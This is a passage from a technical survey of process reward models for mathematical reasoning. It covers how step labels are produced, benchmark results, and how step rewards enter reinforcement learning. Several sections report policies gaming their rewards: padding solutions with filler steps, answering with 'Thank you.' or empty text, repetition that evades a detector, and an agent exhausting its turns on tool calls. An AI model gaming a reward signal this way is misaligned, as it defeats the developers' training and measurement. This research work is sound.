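A step label can mean either that the step is correct or that the policy can still reach the correct answer from that prefix (the problem and the steps written so far). In the problem about pupils who cycle, striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 has a correctness label of 0. But a policy that continues from "the share is 1/4" will nearly always reach the correct answer, 50, so the success probability is close to 1. On hard problems, a sound step can have a low success probability.

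Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, reserve the name "process reward model" for models that predict correctness and call those that predict the probability of success "value models". Many other researchers use "PRM" for both. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, found that a correctness model was better at detecting errors early in a solution and a value model was better later. They trained one model with a separate output for each and ranked solutions by a weighted sum of the two outputs. With a 7-billion-parameter base model, this method chose a correct solution 68.3% of the time on average across three benchmarks, compared with 66.3% using correctness alone.

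A step's correctness is hard to define after the first mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3. The algebra that follows may be valid but uses the wrong number. Most datasets therefore record only where the first error is.

### Human experts

Zheng and colleagues collected expert labels for ProcessBench, a test set of 3,400 solutions written by twelve open language models. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets of competition problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam, but they hesitated when they didn't know how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions.

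ProcessBench had three experts check each solution. If they disagreed, it added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth until three gave the same verdict, and it discarded the solution if that never happened. About 30% of the solutions were discarded. Among the flawed solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on the location of the error in only 47.8% of cases on Omni-MATH, compared with 66.7% on GSM8K. ProcessBench scores therefore apply to mistakes that experts can agree on, and a model would probably do worse on the disputed ones.

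The experts also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. These wrong steps are a problem for any method that infers the quality of steps from final answers, and the problem gets worse as the mathematics gets harder.

### Counting successful rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. For each step, a language model called the completer takes the solution up to and including that step and writes eight continuations, or rollouts, each ending in a final answer. A program checks these answers against the reference answer. The "soft" label is the share of rollouts that reach the reference answer, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. The team labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way.

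When the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions per problem from a 67-billion-parameter model, it reached 47.0% on MATH, compared with 45.3% for an ORM and 45.4% for majority voting. It also did better than a PRM trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to having four times as much data and to GPT-4 having written the solutions in PRM800K, which differ from those of the open models they tested.

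But eight rollouts are a small sample. If the true success probability is p, the share of N independent rollouts that succeed has a standard error of

√( p × (1 − p) / N ).

For p = 0.5 and N = 8, the standard error is 0.18, so the soft label can easily fall anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 rollouts per step.

Hard labels have a different problem. The chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which gives the following chances of a "good" label:

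| True success probability | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With eight rollouts, a prefix from which the policy fails nine times out of ten still gets a "good" label 57% of the time. More rollouts make the rule more lenient, and with enough of them almost every prefix passes. Consistent with this, Wang, Li and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time at four rollouts but less often with more, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as the number of rollouts grew.

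Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold from one to seven successes in eight and found that PRMs got worse as the threshold rose, probably because sound steps on hard problems often have a low success probability. If such a step has p = 0.3, a rule that requires four successes rejects it 81% of the time. A rule that requires only one success rejects it 6% of the time, but in a solution with ten such steps, there is still a 45% chance that at least one gets a "bad" label.

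*From Static to Dynamic* (2025) keeps the soft label as the training target and argues that values near 0.5 then influence training less. But a label of 0.5 doesn't show how reliable it is, because four successes in eight and 400 in 800 both produce it. The BetaPRM method uses the counts themselves.

Rollouts also take a lot of compute. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate token use from a million solutions averaging 8.8 steps and 625 tokens. Eight rollouts per step, each on average half the length of a full solution, come to about 22,000 generated tokens per solution, compared with about 1,900 for a judge.

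Looking only for the first error can reduce computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes an earlier method, OmegaPRM, that does this by binary search. It tests the middle step, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, and so on, so sixteen steps take about four tests. The search relies on every prefix before the error passing and every later one failing, so one unlucky batch of rollouts can send it into the wrong half.

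*SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce both the computation needed to produce rollout labels and the noise in them. When Fan and colleagues retrained its PRM on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 61.7 on ProcessBench. The same model scored 63.8 when they only prompted it to judge the steps.

### A language model as judge

A language model acting as a judge reads the problem and the solution, comments on each step in turn and stops at the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and with rollouts, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained two more PRMs on the Math-Shepherd data and PRM800K, starting all four from the same 7-billion-parameter model. ProcessBench scores a PRM by F1, the harmonic mean of its accuracies on flawed and flawless solutions, so a PRM that accepts every solution scores zero.

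| Labels | Solutions | Correct answers, best of 8 | F1 on GSM8K | F1 on Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Rollout labels work well on grade-school problems but poorly on Olympiad problems, where many solutions reach the right answer despite wrong steps. The human labels gave the best overall results with the least data, but they cover different problems and solutions, so only the two middle rows are a controlled comparison.

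The two kinds of automatic label also lead to different mistakes. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts marked only 54% of flawless solutions as correct and located 12% of the errors. The PRM trained on the judge's labels marked 95% of flawless solutions as correct but located only 22% of the errors, so it was too lenient.

The last three rows rank in reverse order in the best-of-8 column, and all four PRMs score below majority voting, which reaches 66.2%. The gaps are small, but a reversal is plausible because a PRM loses best-of-N accuracy when it rejects correct answers that rest on a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues also found that several published PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step, which contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so those PRMs were working largely as ORMs.

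### Keeping labels on which rollouts and judge agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two sources by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the judge placed the first error at the same step, or both found none. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

A rough calculation shows why agreement helps. Suppose each method finds the true error in 60% of flawed solutions and otherwise picks one of nine wrong places at random. If the methods err independently, both are right in 36% of cases and both pick the same wrong place in 0.4 × 0.4 / 9, or about 2%, so about 95% of the labels they agree on are right. Real errors are less independent, because both methods tend to fail on hard problems. The filter also discards cases like the cancelled digits, where a good judge rejects the step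 but the rollouts succeed, so a PRM trained on the filtered labels gets few examples of unsound steps that lead to correct answers.

The team scaled this filtering up to 3 million solutions and kept about half. The resulting Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached an average F1 of 73.5, well above the 61.2 of the much larger judge that had helped to label its data. Hard and soft labels had performed alike on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft labels give many correct steps a target below 1, which blurs the distinction between correct and incorrect steps.

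### Training with few step labels or none

Fan and colleagues call their method of teaching step checks with outcome labels TIPS. They derive a bound on how much the written check must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(outcome) − h(e) − H(outcome | steps).

H(outcome) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the solution is right before the model writes its check. The second term, h(e), is the entropy for an error rate of e in the final verdicts. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know which steps are correct. If the outcome is initially a 50/50 guess (1 bit), the verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits) and the last term is 0.2 bits, the check must contain at least 0.33 bits about the steps. That isn't much for a whole solution, and the guarantee disappears when step correctness is a poor predictor of the outcome, as it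 is on the hardest problems.

The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound. Fan and colleagues also trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to solve problems instead of checking them. This lowered its ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 62.8, while TIPS raised it from 63.8 to 77.7, so the improvement doesn't come from better problem-solving. Two annotators with PhD-level training examined 60 of the TIPS-trained model's checks. The model had located the first error correctly in 47, and in 38 it had also explained the error correctly. TIPS needs fewer labels but more compute to use, because each check takes about 1,800 tokens, nearly as many as a judge's.

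Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without outcome labels as well. They insert a "+" or "−" after each step of a solution and read off the probability that an ordinary language model assigns to each marker. Suppose the model gives "+" a probability of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 after the three steps of the cyclist solution, as long as all earlier steps carry a "+". The possible positions of the first error then score as follows:

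- step 1: 0.1
- step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.11
- no error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.16

The method scores many solutions in one long text, so that each marked solution serves as an example for the next. The joint score could become very high just because every solution carried the same label, so the team had to add a correction. They then trained a PRM by reinforcement learning to choose the error positions with the best joint score. Training took 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

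The unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4 on ProcessBench, above the 37.2 of the same language model scoring each solution separately but below PRMs trained on human labels. When selecting among eight solutions, it scored 60.1%, against 60.0% for a PRM trained on the same solutions with their human labels. It was also more stable as a training reward. Two policies completed reinforcement learning against it without visible reward hacking, whereas the supervised PRM broke down within 50 iterations on one of them and after several hundred on the other. On a third policy both PRMs failed, and Gadetsky and colleagues can't yet explain the difference. The labels come from the language model's own judgments, so any mistake that it judges correct will receive a "+".

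Other cheap labeling methods have done worse. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels.

### Choosing which steps to label

Uncertainty estimates can reduce labeling costs by identifying which solutions to label. ActPRM, a method by Duan and colleagues, adds many small output layers, or heads, to one language model. The heads start with different random weights, and each predicts whether a step is correct. ActPRM sends a solution to the judge only if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the average prediction has confidence below 95% or the standard deviation across heads exceeds 0.005. Duan and colleagues call the first criterion aleatoric and the second epistemic, though a prediction near 50% can also result from too little training data.

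Duan and colleagues first tested this on 100,000 solutions. Labelling all of them gave an F1 of 67.3. ActPRM reached the same score with half the labels, while labelling a random half scored 3.3 points lower. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone. They then ran ActPRM over 1.06 million new solutions and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B judge the 563,030 that ActPRM marked as uncertain. The final PRM scored 75.0, slightly above the 74.3 of UniversalPRM, an earlier model that had used four judge prompts per solution. They estimate ActPRM's annotation cost at 20% of UniversalPRM's and 6% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's.

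Those estimates count generated tokens and ignore the size of the model that generates them. Some of the gain also comes from a better judge and more varied problems, since 100,000 randomly chosen solutions to different problems had already beaten PRM800K by about ten points. But selection also helped, since 256,000 selected solutions gave better results than 256,000 random ones with the same judge. Selection misses confident mistakes, because an error that all the heads share never reaches the judge. The heads share one underlying model, and the threshold of half a percentage point suggests that they rarely differ by much.

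Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, use the uncertainty of the model that wrote the solution to choose which steps to test first. They compute entropy from the model's token probabilities and find the steps where entropy rises most. If the solution's answer is wrong, they run rollouts from those steps first. Once the weighted share of successful rollouts from a step falls below the share from the problem alone, they label that step and all later steps as wrong.

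On 1,500 solutions, the uncertainty-guided search used 52% fewer step tests and 40% fewer tokens than a binary search for the first error. PRMs trained on 40,000 solutions labelled by these two methods scored 40.3 and 40.7 on ProcessBench, while one trained with randomly placed error labels scored 23.5. The search usually stopped after testing one or two steps, and Han and colleagues infer from this that uncertainty points to the error. Stopping early is weaker evidence than it seems, because rollouts from any step after a fatal mistake will mostly fail, so the search can stop at a step after the real error and label the error as correct. Han and colleagues also label every step as correct when the final answer is right, although nearly a fifth of such solutions to MATH problems in ProcessBench contained an error. They favour solutions that the model was unsure about, which may well raise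 that share.

### Recent benchmark scores

These are average F1 scores on ProcessBench. The underlying models differ, so differences in the scores can't be attributed to the labels alone.

| System | Step labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 7B | Rollouts at uncertain steps | 40.3 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, 14B | None | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 73.5 |
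| ActPRM, 7B | Judge, uncertain solutions only | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Rollouts and judge in agreement | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted as judge | None | 79.4 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as judge | None | 81.6 |
| TIPS, 4B | None (outcome labels only) | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, prompted as judge | None | 87.9 |

The highest-scoring systems, in the last rows of the table, write out their reasoning before they judge. OpenAI's o1-mini dates from 2024, and newer models have replaced GPT-5.4-Instruct, so these scores don't show the limit of what current systems can do.

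*PRMBench* (2025) tests PRMs on errors made by altering correct steps. The errors fall under simplicity (redundant or circular steps), soundness (false or inconsistent steps) and sensitivity (missing conditions or misleading details). The scores are much closer together than on ProcessBench. Duan and colleagues report 65.5 for both ActPRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 68.2 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B and 68.8 for o1-mini. PRMs did worst on simplicity, where ActPRM scored 53.6, compared with 75.2 on sensitivity. Labels that record only the first wrong step do little to train a PRM to penalize steps that are true but unnecessary.

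### Combining step scores with a majority vote

Since PRMs trained on noisy labels often do worse than majority voting, Han and colleagues combine PRM scores with voting in two ways. Both use a solution's lowest step score as its overall score. The Hybrid Majority Reward vote picks the most common answer if at least half of the solutions give it, and otherwise picks the answer of the highest-scoring solution. The Weighted Reward-Frequency vote computes each answer's average score and frequency, rescales both to between 0 and 1, and picks the answer with the highest mean of the two.

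The rules can disagree. Suppose ten solutions give four answers:

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Rescaled frequency | Rescaled score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| B | 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| D | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Majority voting picks A. No answer gets half the votes, so the hybrid rule uses the highest-scoring solution and picks D, provided that no solution with answer A or B scores above 0.90. The weighted rule picks B, which has fairly wide support and good scores.

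In tests with three PRMs on MATH and a harder variant of GSM8K, both rules beat majority voting and the PRM alone, and the weighted rule was more robust. The room for improvement was limited because, with 128 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, all 128 were right on more than half of the problems and all were wrong on about 100. Majority voting reliably found the right answer when it appeared more than 60 times, and PRMs were most useful when it appeared fewer than 20 times.

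Combining PRM scores with majority voting doesn't always help. Wang, Li and colleagues had earlier added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer. This raised their 67-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47.0% to 48.1% on MATH but lowered it from 93.3% to 92.5% on GSM8K, where the PRM alone was already much better than the vote. Han and colleagues likewise warn that their rules may not help, or may even do harm, where majority voting performs poorly.

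## Do step rewards still help when a policy is trained on them, and outside mathematics?

In mathematics, step rewards can speed up reinforcement learning and raise accuracy by a few points. But a policy trained on raw PRM scores soon learns to exploit them. The methods that work limit the reward for each step, keep checking final answers, or do both. Experiments outside mathematics are fewer and smaller, and policies exploit step rewards there too.

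### How step rewards enter training

The simplest reward for a mathematics solution is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Developers who want to use a PRM add its scores to this reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, maximise

average of [ correct(y) + α × Σ r(step k) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where correct(y) is the 1 or 0 for the answer of solution y, r(step k) is the PRM's score after step k, and α sets the weight of the step scores.

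For each step, the training algorithm computes a return, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the solution. It then subtracts a baseline, often the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem, to get the step's advantage. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more probable and steps with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two of four sampled solutions reach the correct answer. If the answer check is the only reward, the baseline for each of those two is 1/3, because one of the other three solutions is correct. Every step in it then gets an advantage of 2/3, including any wrong step. With step rewards, steps in the same solution can have different advantages.

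### Padding a solution with easy steps

Adding up step scores gives the policy a reason to write more steps. Take a correct solution whose four steps score 0.9 each, and a wrong one whose steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. The policy can pad either of them with ten easy steps, such as restatements of the question, that score 0.95 each. The totals depend on the rule for combining the scores:

| Rule | Correct | Correct, padded | Wrong | Wrong, padded |
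|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 13.1 | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| Product | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Product, adjusted for length | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

When the step rewards are summed, the padded wrong solution scores 11.7 and the plain correct one scores 3.6. Adding the 5 points that Gao, Xu and colleagues gave for a correct answer in their experiments would raise the correct solution's score to only 8.6.

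Their policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, found this exploit. In one of its solutions the opening steps were generic ("Understand pattern", "Find known numbers") and scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Many more followed, some of them only a single word or an emoji. The PRM gave these late steps low scores of 0.12 to 0.20, but a low positive score still adds to a sum, and the whole solution earned 146 points. Accuracy on MATH collapsed:

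| Reward used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% |
| Answer check and raw PRM scores | 11.2% |
| Answer check and clipped PRM scores | 30.3% |
| Answer check and PRM score differences | 30.7% |
| Answer check and both repairs | 31.4% |

The figure for raw PRM scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, and accuracy fell further in later passes. The ORM gave no improvement, presumably because it only estimates what the answer check already determines.

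Clipping subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any positive result to zero, so a good step gets no reward and a bad step gets a negative one. The other repair, which Gao, Xu and colleagues call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. These differences cancel when they are summed, so the return from each step is just that step's score, however many steps follow. The two repairs prevented the collapse, but the gain over the answer check alone was less than one point. Penalising or normalising for length was less reliable, and in tests on artificial solutions both could still favour repetition.

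Multiplying the scores causes the opposite problem. *PSPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the product favours short solutions, so the policy learns to write fewer steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as the reward, which has the same effect because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. Li and colleagues take the t-th root of the product for a solution with t steps. As the third row of the table shows, padding then raises the reward again whenever it scores above the solution's average. They also multiply the result by a curve that can favour a moderate number of steps. This counteracts the problem but requires the developer to know roughly how long a good solution should be.

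### Rewarding the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) noticed that developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score but train policies on the sum of the scores. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum for training as well. Every step up to and including the weakest one gets the weakest step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to exp(−r/T) and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 become rewards of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.2.

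They trained a PRM on the human labels of PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The PRM favoured steps that planned the solution over steps that carried it out, so the policy learned to plan without solving anything. With the minimum, training stayed stable for over 200 steps. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems:

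| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM, minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, plus answer check on a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM did about as well as the answer check without using reference answers during reinforcement learning, and it reached the same accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two scored highest for all three policies, but the headline 53.3% depends on one small test, the 2023 AMC competition, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, all three ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B average between 45% and 46%. Cheng and colleagues also report each run's best saved checkpoint, which overstates the performance of runs that later break down.

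In every experiment, runs that relied on the PRM alone broke down. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so at training step 270, when the policy began to answer problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The PRM scores a step without information about whether anything follows, and a harmless opening remark contains no mistake. Using the minimum step score encourages this exploit, since a response that attempts nothing has no weak step. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent it.

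Answer checks can also fail. In a run with doubled step rewards, some long and highly repetitive responses still ended in the right answer. They received the reward for correctness, the policy learned to repeat itself, and training collapsed within five steps. Cheng and colleagues tried giving such responses no reward, but the policy produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

### Rewarding progress

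A different approach is to change what the step score measures. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward a step by how much it changes the success probability:

progress = success probability after the step − success probability before it.

If each step's reward is the change in the estimated probability of success, a step that only restates the question earns nothing. A step that raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, even if the solution later fails. The rewards for a whole solution sum to the final probability minus the initial one, so padding can't raise the total as long as the estimates are accurate. Jia and colleagues' result on rewarding advantages also supports this choice of reward.

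The success probability depends on the policy used to measure it. Setlur and colleagues show that rewarding progress measured with the policy in training leads to the same updates as the outcome reward alone. They therefore measure progress with a second policy, the prover. A prover that is too weak fails from almost everywhere, and one that is too strong succeeds from almost everywhere, so neither separates good steps from bad ones.

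Provers that take the best of K attempts, and so succeed if any attempt does, show this numerically. Take two steps from which the policy succeeds 10% and 30% of the time:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The prover with four attempts separates the steps best. A prover can even be weaker than the policy it helps train, as long as it doesn't rank the steps too differently. When Setlur and colleagues instead used a strong prover's raw success probability as the reward, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

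Two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, were trained on outcome rewards together with rewards from verifiers trained to predict progress. Accuracy on MATH was more than 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone, and the smaller model matched the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times as fast. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both policies, although both soon surpassed it. The trained policies also solved problems that the original ones had failed in 256 attempts. These results show the largest measured benefit of step rewards over outcome rewards among these methods, but they come from one set of problems and fairly small models.

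### Updating the reward model with the policy

A frozen PRM becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the solutions it was trained on. Retraining it on fresh step labels during reinforcement learning would cost too much, so Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use a PRM that needs only outcome labels. Their method, PRIME, relies on the implied reward from DPO. The PRM is a second language model, π_φ, and each token y_t of a solution earns

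r(y_t) = β × log( π_φ(y_t | text so far) / π_ref(y_t | text so far) ),

where π_ref is a reference model. If the PRM finds a token twice as probable as the reference model does, the token earns 0.035 at their setting of β = 0.05.

Each round of training has four parts:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. PRIME drops problems on which the policy succeeds too often or too rarely.
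3. The PRM's weights change so that σ(sum of token rewards) better predicts which solutions were correct.
4. The policy trains on the token rewards and the answer check together.

The PRM and the reference model start out identical, so every token reward is zero at first.

After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% when trained with the answer check alone and 28.8% before reinforcement learning. PRIME reached the same training reward as the answer check alone in 40% as many steps. Cui and colleagues also tested a PRM that they trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then froze. It was accurate at first but got steadily worse as the policy changed, while PRMs that they kept updating became more accurate.

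PRIME does not show that its token rewards locate mistakes. Training constrains only the sum of these rewards, and many ways of dividing that sum among tokens fit the outcome labels equally well. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced this kind of PRM, reports that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. PRIME's advantage over outcome rewards also looks smaller when compared across studies. Cheng and colleagues list an average of 48.9% on their five tests for PRIME's final model and 48.3% for their own run with only an answer check. Both started from the same base model but used different data.

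### DeepSeek's objections and later practice

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that learned mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on outcomes. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale.
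- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It published no measurements from these attempts and cautioned that its failure does not rule PRMs out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that step rewards might also have discouraged R1 from correcting itself partway through a solution, which it learned to do with outcome rewards. This fits the finding by Lee and colleagues that PRMs do badly on solutions that recover from a mistake.

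Later work answers the first objection best. PRIME scores tokens, so it doesn't have to define steps. *ExpRL* (2026) splits solutions at the headings the policy already writes, which appeared in 98.3% of the untrained model's solutions. But the policy can change how it uses headings during training. The number of headings collapsed in a run with process rewards and a length limit. It stayed varied in a run on a related model without the limit, so the limit was probably the main cause.

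The second objection has weakened as automatic labels have improved. The third still holds for a PRM used alone, and most of the fixes keep some outcome reward. *VeriGate* (2026) uses the answer check to gate the step supervision. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar method for programming, in which the reasoning earns a reward only if the code runs successfully. Such gating would reduce the padded wrong solution's 11.7 points to zero, but the padded correct solution would still earn 13.1 against 3.6, so step scores also need a limit. *Recycling Failures* (2026) uses the PRM to find the wrong step in a failed solution and builds new training material from that point.

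DeepSeek has returned to judging the reasoning, though without step scores. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to find flaws in a mathematical proof and grade the proof as a whole, then trained a proof-writing model to earn high grades. A second check tests whether the flaws the verifier reports are real. DeepSeek alternated between improving the verifier and improving the writer, using extra computation instead of human annotators to label proofs that had become hard to verify. This handles a changing policy much as PRIME does, but for whole proofs.

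Some researchers worry that rewarding a model's visible reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answers. One reply is to use step labels only to select and check responses, not in training.

### Feedback on parts of a written answer

Most of these repairs depend on a program that can check the answer. Essays and advice have no reference answer, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its reliable rewards don't extend well to such tasks. When DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the policy exploited it, and performance on programming contests fell while the reward rose. More detailed feedback could help most with tasks that have no reference answer, but there is less evidence for it there.

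In the best-known early experiment, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark faults in long answers to factual questions. A "step" could be part of a sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, a sentence for factual errors, and the whole answer for missing information. They trained a separate reward model for each of these three types of fault, then trained the policy on a weighted sum of the rewards. In their tests, this produced better answers than a single reward model trained on overall preferences. Developers can also change which faults the policy is most strongly trained to avoid by adjusting the weights. For example, a heavier weight on relevance made answers shorter.

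Wu and colleagues also trained a policy to avoid toxic text, using a program that scored toxicity after every sentence. The reward for each sentence was the toxicity score before it minus the score after it, the same idea as rewarding progress. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity more than a single reward for the whole text did. These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about current models because the policies had fewer than a billion parameters.

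### Actions and turns of an agent

Steps are easier to define for an agent, a language model that carries out a task by using tools over many turns. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), a step is one action. The method fits the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons between two attempts at the same task, using the sum of each attempt's action rewards as its total reward.

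The action rewards have the same log-ratio form as PRIME's token rewards, but they can be learned from a ranking of two attempts, so the method suits preference data. The paper describes PRIME as limited to outcomes that are either right or wrong. The method shares PRIME's weakness, because a ranking doesn't directly show which action made one attempt better. If one attempt's total reward should be 2 points higher, the model can assign the whole difference to one action or spread it over ten.

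*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports an experiment in which step rewards both helped and hurt a video-editing agent. Each turn counts as a step, and a judge rewards good habits such as inspecting the video and reflecting on the work so far. With a fixed weight on these rewards, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, used up its turns and often stopped before committing to a final edit. This is another form of the padding problem, since each inspection is sensible by itself.

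Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 prevented this. With this schedule, the agent's score on one editing task, Fine Cut, improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome rewards alone. The agent also kept the longer reasoning and more frequent reflection that the early rewards had encouraged. The result suggests that step rewards are most useful early in training, when complete successes are rare. But the validation set had only 81 tasks. A developer also has to know when to switch the step rewards off, which is easier with an outcome score to watch.

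Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that an agent's confidence can be calibrated at every step but not for the whole attempt, because errors at different steps are related.

### Scoring by written criteria

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a judge, usually another language model, applies to a response. *FaithMed* (2026) uses rubrics to reward single steps of a medical agent that searches for evidence before it answers. A step consists of a piece of reasoning and the action that follows it, and the criteria depend on the situation:

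| Situation | What the judge assesses |
|---|---|
| First step | How the agent frames the question (Ask) |
| Search | How it looks for evidence (Acquire) |
| Any step after a search has returned something | How it evaluates and uses the evidence (Appraise, Apply) |
| Final answer | How it assesses the result (Assess) |

A step can fall into several of these categories at once. *FaithMed* then compares the step's score with those of other steps taken in similar situations with similar evidence, and rewards the step only if it scores higher. An average step earns about zero, which should give some protection against padding with ordinary searches.

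Comparing steps in this way doesn't remove the judge's errors. If the judge scores a confident summary of a weak study as though it were a careful appraisal, the policy can learn to write more such summaries. In the medical experiment by Yang and colleagues, the policy exploited a judge of this kind that scored whole responses. Applying such criteria to each step gives the policy more precise feedback on what the judge rewards, including where the judge is wrong.

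## How can a reward model report how unsure it is?

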